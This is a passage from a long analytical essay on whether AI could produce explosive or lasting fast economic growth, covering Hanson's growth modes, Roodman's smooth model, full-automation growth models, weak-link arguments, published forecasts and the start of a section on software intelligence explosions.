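David and Wright quote the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who argue that technologies with many uses also make research more productive in the industries that adopt them. Computers clearly helped scientists and engineers, for example, yet productivity growth fell back after 2003. To avoid a similar slowdown, AI would probably have to do much of the research itself instead of just making researchers more productive. In the equation, g would then rise as AI spread, and growth could stay high after adoption was complete.

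Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that inventions don't raise output until people use them, however fast they come. This is a good argument for a delay but a weaker one against lasting fast growth. If a technology worth G = 0.3 arrives every 30 years, these technologies add 0.3/30, or one percentage point, to annual growth over the long run. If AI researchers cut the interval to ten years, the technologies add three points. This average is the same whether each technology takes 20 or 50 years to spread, because several can spread at once.

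If firms could handle only one reorganisation at a time, diffusion would permanently limit the growth rate, and faster invention would only add to the backlog of unused inventions. A factory that is still moving its machines for unit drive, for example, may be unable to reorganise again for robots. Electricity and the internet don't settle whether firms have this limit, because in both cases people did the inventing as well as the reorganising.

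### Telling a faded surge from a delayed one

Slow productivity growth could mean that a surge is over or that it hasn't started. Productivity grew slowly in American manufacturing in 1900, before the surge from electricity, and in American business in 2005, after the surge from the internet. Other evidence can distinguish the two cases.

| What to look at | If the surge has faded | If the surge is delayed |
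|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | Most firms have finished | Most firms use the technology within old routines |
| Spending on training and redesign | Falling | High or rising |
| Heaviest users | Their growth slows the most | Those that finish reorganising pull ahead |
| Total factor productivity | Rose earlier, then slowed | Hasn't risen much yet |

AI in 2026 mostly matches the last column. It could also never produce a surge, and the two cases would look much the same for several years. The best way to tell them apart is to follow firms that have finished rebuilding their work around AI. If even they gain little, there is no reason to expect the rest of the economy to gain more.

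The number of reorganised firms matters, not just the number of users. Electric motors supplied half of factory power in 1919, yet total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by only 0.2% a year over the previous decade. The AI equivalent of unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, might be a company handing whole tasks to AI systems and changing its staffing, deadlines and checks to suit.

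The timing of electricity's productivity surge is little help in predicting when AI might cause one. A San Francisco Fed timeline (2026) sets the history of AI beside that of electricity, with machine learning emerging in the 1990s and ChatGPT in 2022. Factory productivity surged about 40 years after the first electric motors. The same delay would put an AI surge in the 2030s if counted from machine learning, but in the 2060s if counted from ChatGPT.

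Even clear turning points can take years to recognise. Fernald cites a statistical model by James Kahn and Robert Rich in which the economy had almost certainly entered a period of low growth by early 2005. But only a few commentators had suggested in 2007 and 2008 that productivity might be slowing, and Kahn and Rich published their model in 2011 and 2013.

Even a delayed surge would be only a one-time rise in the level of productivity unless growth stayed high after firms had reorganised. If adoption continued at the pace in the Census figures, AI would reach nine in ten American firms sometime between about 2034 and 2039, and reorganising would take them longer. A boom in the late 2020s would therefore be compatible with either a brief or a lasting singularity.

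## The view that growth moves in lasting steps

Hanson thinks only a handful of innovations have ever changed the growth rate of the whole economy, and that each of those changes lasted. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, calls these changes singularities. In each one, growth speeds up abruptly and then holds steady at the new rate through many doublings of the economy. He thinks nearly all other inventions, even fire, writing and computers, have been like the internet, which raised American productivity for about eight years and then left growth roughly where it had been.

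### Two million years of output

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this idea to 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to the year 2000. Most of them come from DeLong (1998), who inferred ancient output from population. Hanson measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence level. DeLong's numbers for the period before 10,000 BC came from one author's 1960 guesses, so Hanson replaced them with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

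His first formula adds up four exponentials:

Y(t) = c₁e^(g₁t) + c₂e^(g₂t) + c₃e^(g₃t) + c₄e^(g₄t).

Each term in the sum is a growth mode with its own constant growth rate. The slowest mode starts out largest, and the faster ones overtake it in turn. The sum fits the series with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

One of the four modes puzzled Hanson. It doubles every 58 years, took over in 1730 and doesn't match any familiar era. He concluded that it was only there to stretch out the change from farming to industry, which a plain sum makes too sudden. So he combined the modes with the CES formula from the first section, leaving out the weights:

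Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

x is output in the old mode and y is output in the new one. With a = 1, the formula is the plain sum. A larger a makes the modes better substitutes and the transition between them sharper, while an a close to zero makes the transition slow. The CES fit needs only three modes, and it has as many adjustable constants as the sum and a slightly smaller error, 1.7%.

| Growth mode | Doubling time (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Overtook earlier modes (sum) | Overtook earlier modes (CES) |
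|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4700 BC | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | 1730 | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 1903 | 2020 |

Hanson usually rounds these doubling times to a quarter of a million years, 900 years and 15 years. The 15-year figure comes from the sum fit, although he prefers the CES fit.

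Hanson also looked for anything that grew at industrial speed before industry dominated. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. He takes this as weak evidence that industrial growth depends on networks of specialists who share what they know, whereas knowledge had earlier spread with seeds and tools.

### A short change and a long era

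Suppose farming makes up 99.9% of an economy and doubles every 900 years, while industry makes up the other 0.1% and doubles every 15 years. After a century, industry is still less than a tenth of the economy, and total output grows by under 0.5% a year. Fifty years later the two are about the same size. After another 50 years, industry is 90% of the economy and total growth is about 4% a year. Growth can't rise much further, because almost everything already grows at the industrial rate. Most of the change in the growth rate happens within about a century, and the new rate then lasts until another mode overtakes industry.

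The CES formula also implies a length for each transition. If the old mode grows at rate g₁ and the new one at g₂, and t counts the years from the date when they are equal, total output grows at the rate

g(t) = g₁ + (g₂ − g₁)/(1 + e^(−a(g₂ − g₁)t)).

The growth rate therefore rises along an S-curve, and the middle 80% of the rise takes 4.4/(a(g₂ − g₁)) years. For farming, Hanson's a is 2.4, so this takes about 2,400 years, or 1% of the doubling time under hunting. The farming rate then lasted for several thousand years. A singularity of this kind is a brief transition to lasting faster growth.

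Industry fits the pattern less well. Its value of a is only 0.094, so the transition to industrial growth takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234. That is still less than half the time the economy took to double in the farming era. But it means the world economy is only about halfway through the transition, and growth should keep rising towards 11% a year.

World output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The CES fit implies that it should have grown 2.7-fold over that period, and a steady 15-year doubling time implies 2.4-fold. Part of the gap may come from measurement, because DeLong's preferred series, which Hanson used, includes extra growth to allow for new kinds of goods.

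### How fast the next mode might be

Hanson forecasts the next step by assuming it will resemble the earlier ones. In the CES fit, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 240 when farming replaced hunting and about 150 when industry replaced farming. He adds a third case that starts before any economy existed. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy grew about 160 times as fast. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three factors gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The fit that uses a sum gives a much wider range, from about three weeks to four years.

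In his 2008 article, he uses rounder figures for the jumps, 60-fold to 250-fold, and expects the economy to double every week to every month. That range roughly fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years. The same jumps would give three weeks to three months if they started from the 15 years mentioned in the article.

The date of the next transition depends on how many doublings a mode lasts. By Hanson's count in 2008, output had doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and already ten times under industry, so another transition was overdue. If industry lasts 16 doublings, as brain growth did before humans appeared, the industrial mode would end around 2075. The paper also dates the next transition to 2067, 2075 or 2120 by counting only doublings after a mode has overtaken the others.

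The transition itself would be quick. With industry's value of a and a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the middle 80% of the transition takes three years. In one case Hanson works through, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In his blog post *Flexible Law Wins*, he gets a similar figure from a simpler rule. He argues that earlier transitions took about a quarter of the previous doubling time, so the next should take roughly five years.

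Hanson says all of this depends on faster modes being possible at all. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of his paper, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. In the May 2000 version, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century, which became "could see" in the later wording that Cold Takes quotes. His estimate of the next doubling time has also changed. In June 1998, in an email list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he put it between one month and four years.

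### After the next mode

Hanson's modes last for a certain number of doublings, however long those take. If the economy doubles every month, a mode of 8 to 16 doublings is over in 8 to 16 months. In another blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he accordingly expects the next mode to last "a year or so before something else changes". His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such an era, in which computer emulations of human brains do nearly all the work. An emulation that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, so an era that was very short for humans could be very long for the emulations.

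In Hanson's scenario, growth doesn't return to its old rate, but the new rate doesn't last long in calendar time either. If every later mode were a hundred times as fast as the one before and had the same number of doublings, a mode lasting one year would be followed by one lasting less than four days, then one lasting 53 minutes. All the modes together would take about 1.01 years. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that an endless series of steps would therefore also reach a mathematical singularity.

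Hanson doubts that many more steps are possible. Even if the economy doubled only every two years, it would double 20 times in 40 years, and he expects it would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades after that.

### Two transitions and very little prehistory

The forecast relies on only two transitions between human economies. The third case compares brain sizes with economic output, and Hanson calls the older eras very speculative. Even if he is right that all the jumps come from one fixed distribution, the next jump has only a one in three chance of falling between the first two human ones, because it is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks looks precise because it comes from so few cases.

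Hanson had even less data for the hunting mode. Between its start and 10,000 BC, he had a single population estimate, half a million people at some time between one million and 500,000 BC. He placed it in the middle of that period, which makes growth look almost perfectly exponential. If the estimate belongs at one million BC, growth slowed, with the doubling time lengthening from about 180,000 to 330,000 years. If it belongs at 500,000 BC, growth accelerated, with the doubling time shortening from about 270,000 to 160,000 years. We can't tell from the data which happened.

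At the recent end of the series, DeLong multiplied the growth of output per head since 1800 by four, because about three-quarters of today's spending is on goods that didn't exist then. This adjustment, which he describes as somewhat arbitrary, accounts for two of the doublings since 1800.

The steps may also have been less abrupt than the word suggests. Archaeologists have found stone-pointed spears 200,000 years older than they expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later villages. Hanson welcomed these findings in *Testing My Growth Model*, arguing that the change to farming should have been about as gradual as the change to industry, with growth speeding up smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago. If farming had the same value of a as industry, the formula would give a transition of about 60,000 years. But his paper estimated a much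 larger a and a transition of 2,400 years. If the model can fit either figure, evidence of gradual change does little to support it.

Growth within each era may not have been steady, either. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to a hyperbola, but he thought it more likely that growth in each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. He also mentioned a version in which growth slowed during each era until a breakthrough started the next one. If that version is right, a singularity would bring a surge that fades within the new era, and Hanson's constant rates would be averages over a rise and a decline.

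### A smooth curve through the same history

Roodman, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, modelled world output since 10,000 BC without any steps. Apart from random shocks and a constant term, his equation is

(dY/dt)/Y = sY^B.

This is the general growth equation from the first section, with B in place of φ − 1. Every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling raises the growth rate by about 46%.

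The main novelty is the shocks. A plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth, which an ordinary fitted curve doesn't account for. Roodman simulated 20 alternative histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BC. In one, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by the year 5000. Actual history mostly falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles of such simulations. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

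On Roodman's graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, preferred this smooth model to three exponentials because it is simpler. Each of Hanson's fits has eight adjustable constants and Roodman's has four, so Hanson's should match the data more closely even if it is wrong. Christiano added that Hanson's model also has trouble accounting for the slow growth of recent decades.

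Roodman tested whether the revolutions could be noise, and the result went against his own model. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for 1870 and 1913, adding the earlier data each time, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile. Since 1990 it has been low in the simulated range four times in a row. Random shocks should scatter the results instead of producing such runs, so he concluded that the 19th century broke with the past. He later wrote that growth may well accelerate in episodes.

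Hanson had run a similar test, fitting his models only to data up to 1900. His sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, and in his series it grew 37-fold. His preferred CES fit predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the arrival of the industrial mode to about 2060.

The smooth model has the better theory behind it. Roodman gives an example in which technology and three other inputs all start at 1 and produce an output of 1. Doubling the three other inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. If the first generation's output adds one unit to every input, all of them rise to 2 and output rises to 4. The next generation then adds four units to each input, which raises the inputs to 6 and output to 36, so output grows fourfold and then ninefold. Economists usually get steady growth from such models by assuming that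 technology or population grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

Roodman knows of no equations as simple as these that produce steps. A plain sum of exponentials can't be literally true, since all its modes have to exist from the beginning. If industry had doubled every 15 years since 10,000 BC, it would have started out 10^239 times smaller than it was in 1903, far less than a single atom. Hanson suggests instead that a new mode can't start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In later posts he describes a feedback loop that stays blocked until conditions change. This could explain why growth jumps, but not why the rate would be constant afterwards.

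### What the two models predict after a jump

The models differ most on what follows a transition. In Roodman's equation without shocks, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate. Suppose AI has just brought the economy to a doubling time of one month. Under Roodman's equation, output would become infinite in 2.6 months. In Hanson's model, the economy keeps doubling every month for about a year and becomes some 4,000 times as large. Neither model describes a return to normal, but in Hanson's the recent past is a good guide to the next few months for part of that year, while in Roodman's it never is.

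Growth since 1950 is the best available test, and it fits steps better than the smooth curve. The curve implies that growth becomes 46% faster each time output doubles, but world growth has been fairly steady through several doublings. For the curve to reach infinity in 2047, growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5%, since 1/(0.55 × 28) is 0.065. Actual growth was about 3%, and starting the formula from that rate would move the date to about 2080. The curve also implies roughly 8% growth a year between 2019 and 2026, when the world economy has again grown only about 3% a year.

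This steadiness may be only a pause. Roodman notes that the most natural explanation for steady growth is a growing population, yet American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while output per head kept growing at about the same rate. Until economists can explain why growth held steady after industrialisation, they can't be confident that it would hold steady after another jump. Roodman also sees a significant chance that there will be no more steps.

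Smooth acceleration could also end in a collapse instead of continuing until it hits a ceiling. Roodman ran a version of his model in which production uses up natural resources faster than sunlight renews them. Output still explodes, but then the resources run down and output collapses. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, but it shows that thousands of years of acceleration could be followed soon by a crash.

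In reply to doubts about his small sample, Hanson says it would be foolish to expect all past patterns to continue, but also foolish to ignore them. Besides counting doublings, he supports his case for another step by arguing that human time and attention are the one permanent shortage in a modern economy, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Machines that could do almost any human job would relieve that shortage everywhere at once, while an invention that improved a single industry would make little difference to total growth.

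## Why growth could stay fast once machines replace labour

Standard growth theory supports a version of Hanson's argument that a shortage of human time holds growth back. Firms can build more machines whenever that is profitable, but they can't build more people, so investment alone has never kept output growing for long. If machines could do all the work, the economy could grow as fast as machines could build more machines. Economists disagree about what would become scarce next, and how soon.

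### Growth without a shortage of workers

A workshop with ten people and ten lathes gains little from an eleventh lathe, and the same is true of a country. As the number of machines per worker rises, each additional machine adds less output, until nearly all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines. After that, output per person grows only if technology improves.

If machines do all the work, every new lathe can come with a new machine to operate it. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much:

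Y = AK.

K is the stock of capital, which now includes robots and computers as well as buildings and tools, and A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by sAK − δK a year, and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − δ.

Suppose an economy invests half of its output, and each year a unit of capital produces its own value and a tenth of the capital wears out. Growth is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4, or 40% a year, which doubles output about every two years. This rate doesn't depend on the amount of capital, K, so in this model the growth effect doesn't fade, and the economy grows as fast after a thousandfold expansion as it did at the start.

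The same formula can give slow growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe the current economy as one that invests 20% of its output, owns capital worth three years of output and loses 5% of that capital each year. With those numbers, growth is 0.2 × ⅓ − 0.05, or 1.7% a year. Machines that replaced every worker but took as long as today's capital to earn back their cost would not speed up growth unless people also saved much more.

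Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use computing prices to estimate that an AI worker whose software is as efficient as the human brain would cost about $15,000 in hardware and electricity. At that price, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if it saved at least 20% of its output, even with no technological progress.

That result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the brain does ten times as much computing as assumed, which is within the range of published estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. If hardware prices kept falling at their recent pace, they would offset that difference in about eight years. The formula also lets cheap AI workers make up for missing equipment. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes into AI workers, which leaves each of them with about $6,400 of other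 equipment, compared with some $420,000 for an American worker today. It is doubtful that the formula still works so far outside the range of real factories.

### Output that pays for research

If productivity (A) stays constant, full automation leads to a lasting increase in the growth rate. If A also rises, growth accelerates. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that AI could restore Kremer's loop between output and ideas. Output would pay for AI systems that do research, much as it once fed more people, who produced more ideas.

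The loop has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If a fully automated economy doubles all its machines, including the ones that do research, output doubles, and better technology then raises it by another 25%. In the example above, A rises from 1 to 1.25 and growth from 40% to 52.5% a year. After another doubling of machines, growth is 68%. An economy that followed this path without limit would reach a mathematical singularity.

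Growth could keep accelerating even if land or minerals were somewhat scarce. If scarcity meant that doubling the machines raised output directly by only 60%, the 25% from research would bring the total back to a doubling, since 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, and growth would hold steady. Growth would speed up if the direct gain were larger than 60% and slow down if it were smaller. But Bloom's estimate is for human researchers in the American economy, and nobody knows whether it would hold for machines.

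Automating production seems to matter more than automating research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), finds that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. If only research were automated, people would still have to build and use what AI invented.

Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and considers it plausible by 2100. But he also thinks stagnation is highly plausible, because slower population growth will probably slow growth in the number of human researchers.

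### Factories that build factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that robot factories could build copies of themselves about once a year with today's physical technology, and faster as that technology improved. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a similar rate from official statistics. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost.

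US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. Binder replaces the workers in these tables with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest the whole system could grow if all its output went back into production. With 2017 production methods, output doubles roughly every year. It still doubles in well under two years if he allows for construction delays, and every 20 months if people consume half of the output. That last rate is close to the 40% a year in the example above.

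An automated economy could double in one year, even though today's capital takes three years to produce its own value, because it would mainly make machinery, materials, energy and factories, with very few consumer goods, and its robots would work around the clock. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

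Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* compares how long the capital in each sector takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. The slowest sector limits the growth of the whole economy, and with current technology that sector is energy production. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

The start would be much slower. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal to switch at once. In Binder's simulation, total production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two years to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production currently doubles about every three years. Suppliers of high-precision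 gears could support about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times current output, but supporting more would require new factories.

Some materials could also run short. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* calculated that extracting today's amounts of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Firms would use less gold as its price rose, but it is important in electronics. Binder answers that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would do little to slow growth. That argument is strong for metals that remain available at a higher price, but weaker for any that firms can neither find nor replace.

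His figures also measure physical output, not GDP. He doesn't convert one into the other, because goods keep getting cheaper as machines make more of them. Steel production, for example, could double every year while its contribution to national income shrank.

### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the best-known case for a smaller effect in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018). In their model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, growth can stay moderate even if machines take over nearly every task, because of Baumol's cost disease. When machines make some things very cheaply, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever still needs human time, and progress there is slow. The model also allows explosive growth, for instance if machines take over everything in both production and research.

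Jones and Tonetti call the remaining human tasks "weak links". In the CES formula from the first section, with equal weights and ρ = −1, output is

Y = 1/(½ × 1/M + ½ × 1/L),

where M and L are the amounts of work done on the two halves of all tasks, and both start at 1. If machines become infinitely productive at the first half, the term with M disappears and output rises only from 1 to 2, the same ceiling as in the first section.

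This example leaves out the people who used to do the first half of the tasks. If they can all move to the second half, L doubles and output rises fourfold. The difference grows as machines take over more tasks.

| Share of tasks left to people | Output if no workers move | Output if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
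| 5% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The same formula can support either side of the debate. Jones and Tonetti point out that infinite productivity in software, which is about 2% of the American economy, would raise output by only 2%. If machines took over cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by 50%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where people keep 10% of tasks and workers can change jobs, and they get a hundredfold increase in output. Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks machines will take over and how easily workers can move between jobs.

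History supports the idea of weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least five percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American total factor productivity would have barely grown since then, even with the same improvement in machines. Growth came mostly from moving tasks from people, who improved slowly, to machines, which improved quickly.

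### The last tasks

Every figure in the table, including the 10,000-fold gain, is a level effect, meaning that it happens once. Growth from this source ends when machines stop taking over new tasks. Until then it could be very fast, and most of it would come late.

Suppose machines take over another 1% of all tasks each year, do them at practically no cost, and all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Output quadruples over the first 50 years, growing at an ordinary-looking 2.8% a year. It quadruples again between years 90 and 95, at 32% a year. If people must always do the last 5% of tasks, growth peaks at 44% in year 95 and then stops, apart from whatever progress people make in their own work.

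Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that slow automation wouldn't prevent explosive growth, because automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first ones. Their argument holds if machines eventually automate every task. If machines get stuck at 95% of tasks, growth speeds up temporarily and then returns to its earlier rate.

Jones and Tonetti simulate a model in which machines can also take over research. In the very long run, growth in the model depends more on the last few per cent of tasks than on all the others. If machines eventually do everything, income becomes infinite at a finite date. If people keep a small, fixed share of tasks, growth rises for many decades and then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the model and slower than growth today. Growth still explodes if the human share shrinks towards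 zero without ever reaching it.

Which case is true matters very little for the next few decades. In both, simulated income per person is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060. But the simulations assume that automation continues at its pace from 1950 to 2023. If AI also made research 25% more productive, the gain after 20 years would be 22% instead of 4%. Jones and Tonetti also warn that their numbers are very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated. The simulations are useful evidence about what happens if automation continues much as before, but they can't show how likely AI is to change its pace.

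### Work that people want from people

People may keep doing some tasks because customers prefer a human. Computers have played better chess than any person for decades, yet people still pay to watch human tournaments. Patients may also prefer human therapists, and parents may prefer human teachers.

Erdil and Besiroglu think people would insist on human work for 5 to 10% of current tasks, and that this is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They calculate that output would rise eightfold even in a pessimistic case, in which people insist on human work for a quarter of all tasks and few other goods can replace it. Spread over ten years, that would be growth of 23% a year.

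Their calculation shows that a burst of growth is possible, but not that growth would stay fast. People's taste for work done by humans is the one weak link that better machines cannot remove. If that taste is permanent, income growth must eventually slow to the pace at which people improve at singing, teaching or playing chess. Factory goods would become almost free, and people would spend nearly all their income on one another's time.

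A country might double its output of drones or power stations every year while its official growth rate stayed close to zero. If AI systems came to own property and buy things for themselves, as Erdil and Besiroglu suggest they might, human tastes would no longer determine all prices. Whether growth had ended would then depend on whether AI systems' purchases were counted along with people's.

### Regulation, land and energy

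Governments could slow automation by restricting large AI systems, or by requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that didn't impose them would gain so much. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Binder likewise argues, in the Forethought interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, that competition would make restraint unstable.

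Nuclear power is a counterexample, since many countries have restricted it for decades despite its usefulness. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI will be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties because they brought military power. That seems plausible for robot factories but much less so for judges, since a country doesn't fall behind its rivals by keeping human judges. A ban on robot factories would probably only delay growth, but a permanent rule that reserves some jobs for people would preserve a weak link.

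There is enough land and energy for the economy to grow considerably at first. Erdil and Besiroglu note that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, and that sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. If the economy grew 40% a year and used land and energy no more efficiently than today, it would need all the habitable land after about 12 years and all the sunlight after about 20.

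Scarcity could slow growth long before anything ran out. Suppose that, because land is fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only 87%, so that output is proportional to K^0.9, where K is the machine stock. In the example that began with 40% annual growth, the machine stock's growth would slow to 22% a year after about 16 years, when the stock was 100 times its original size. Growth would fall below 3% a year after about 137 years, when the stock was a million times its original size. The stock would never exceed about ten million times its original size.

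Growth in that economy fades over more than a century, so it is neither a short burst nor a lasting higher rate. But if better technology added the 25% per doubling implied by Bloom's estimate, it would more than make up for the fixed supply of land, and growth would accelerate instead. A small fixed input therefore keeps growth from staying fast only if research can't find ways to use less of it.

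### What the models and forecasts assume

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, combines several of these forces. Investment buys chips and better software, which let AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. In the model, the least productive tasks limit total output, and expanding quickly costs more than expanding slowly. Epoch AI announced the model with a prediction of 30% annual growth and full automation within decades.

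One reason to treat that prediction with caution is that the model assumes every decision is made by a planner who knows exactly how automation will go. On that assumption, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. That is 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. Real investors don't know whether AI will ever replace most workers, so actual growth would probably be slower.

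*GATE* is also a poor guide to what happens after full automation, because it assumes that growth eventually becomes constant. In the model, AI improves chips and AI software but no other technology, so the economy gradually settles into the constant growth of Y = AK. The paper leaves out wider research partly because including it would often produce hyperbolic growth, and its method can't handle infinite consumption.

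Other forecasts differ enormously. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* collects several, including simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. A RAND study compares a world where AI only assists people with one where it can fully replace them. Davidson cites a survey of experts on growth up to 2100.

| Forecast | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) | Full automation within 20 years | About 18% a year |
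| RAND | AI that can replace workers, compared with AI that only assists them | 3.8 percentage points more growth a year on average |
| Jones and Tonetti | Automation develops from its past pace | Income 19% higher by 2060 |
| Experts cited by Davidson | No particular assumption about AI | 2.1% a year per person until 2100 |

All the experts thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5% a year. But the organisers had shown them growth figures only for the 20th century and hadn't mentioned AI. The experts also rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. Forecasts for the next decade are lower still. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Simon Bunel get 0.7 points with a similar method. These economists are forecasting the effects of partial automation, so their estimates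 are compatible with the 18%.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all tasks, and think a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. They examined nine objections and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. However, a single year of 30% growth counts as explosive under their definition, unless it is just recovery from a crash. Their estimate therefore includes bursts that end once automation is complete, so the probability of lasting fast growth must be lower.

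In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such growth was near. If machines were about to replace labour, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital owners' share of income should be rising towards 100%. He concluded that a singularity was not near. However, capital's share of income in American business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti.

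A rise in capital's share of income is weak evidence on its own, because market power or lower wages can also cause it. A stable share wouldn't rule out explosive growth either. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, growth eventually explodes while capital's share stays at about 37%. The growth rate is no better as an early sign, because the simulated economy that explodes and the one that falls back to 0.5% growth a year look the same for the first 75 years.

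## How long an explosion in AI capability could run

In the models of explosive economic growth, machines can do nearly every job. A smaller feedback loop would require them to do only one job, AI research. If AI systems could replace the people who build them, Good's intelligence explosion could happen inside one company while people still did most other work.

The simplest kind of explosion in AI capability needs no new hardware. A company's AI systems look for better training methods, better data and more efficient ways to run their successors. Whenever they double the efficiency of the software, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this loop could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

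### Research that gets harder

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. A common equation for progress, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

δ is a constant. λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β is positive, because each advance makes the next one harder to find. If the number of human researchers is constant, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time. But if AI systems do the research, L is the computing power C multiplied by A, and the equation becomes

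dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

This is the general growth equation from the first section, with φ = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The ratio is easier to measure because it is roughly the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles.

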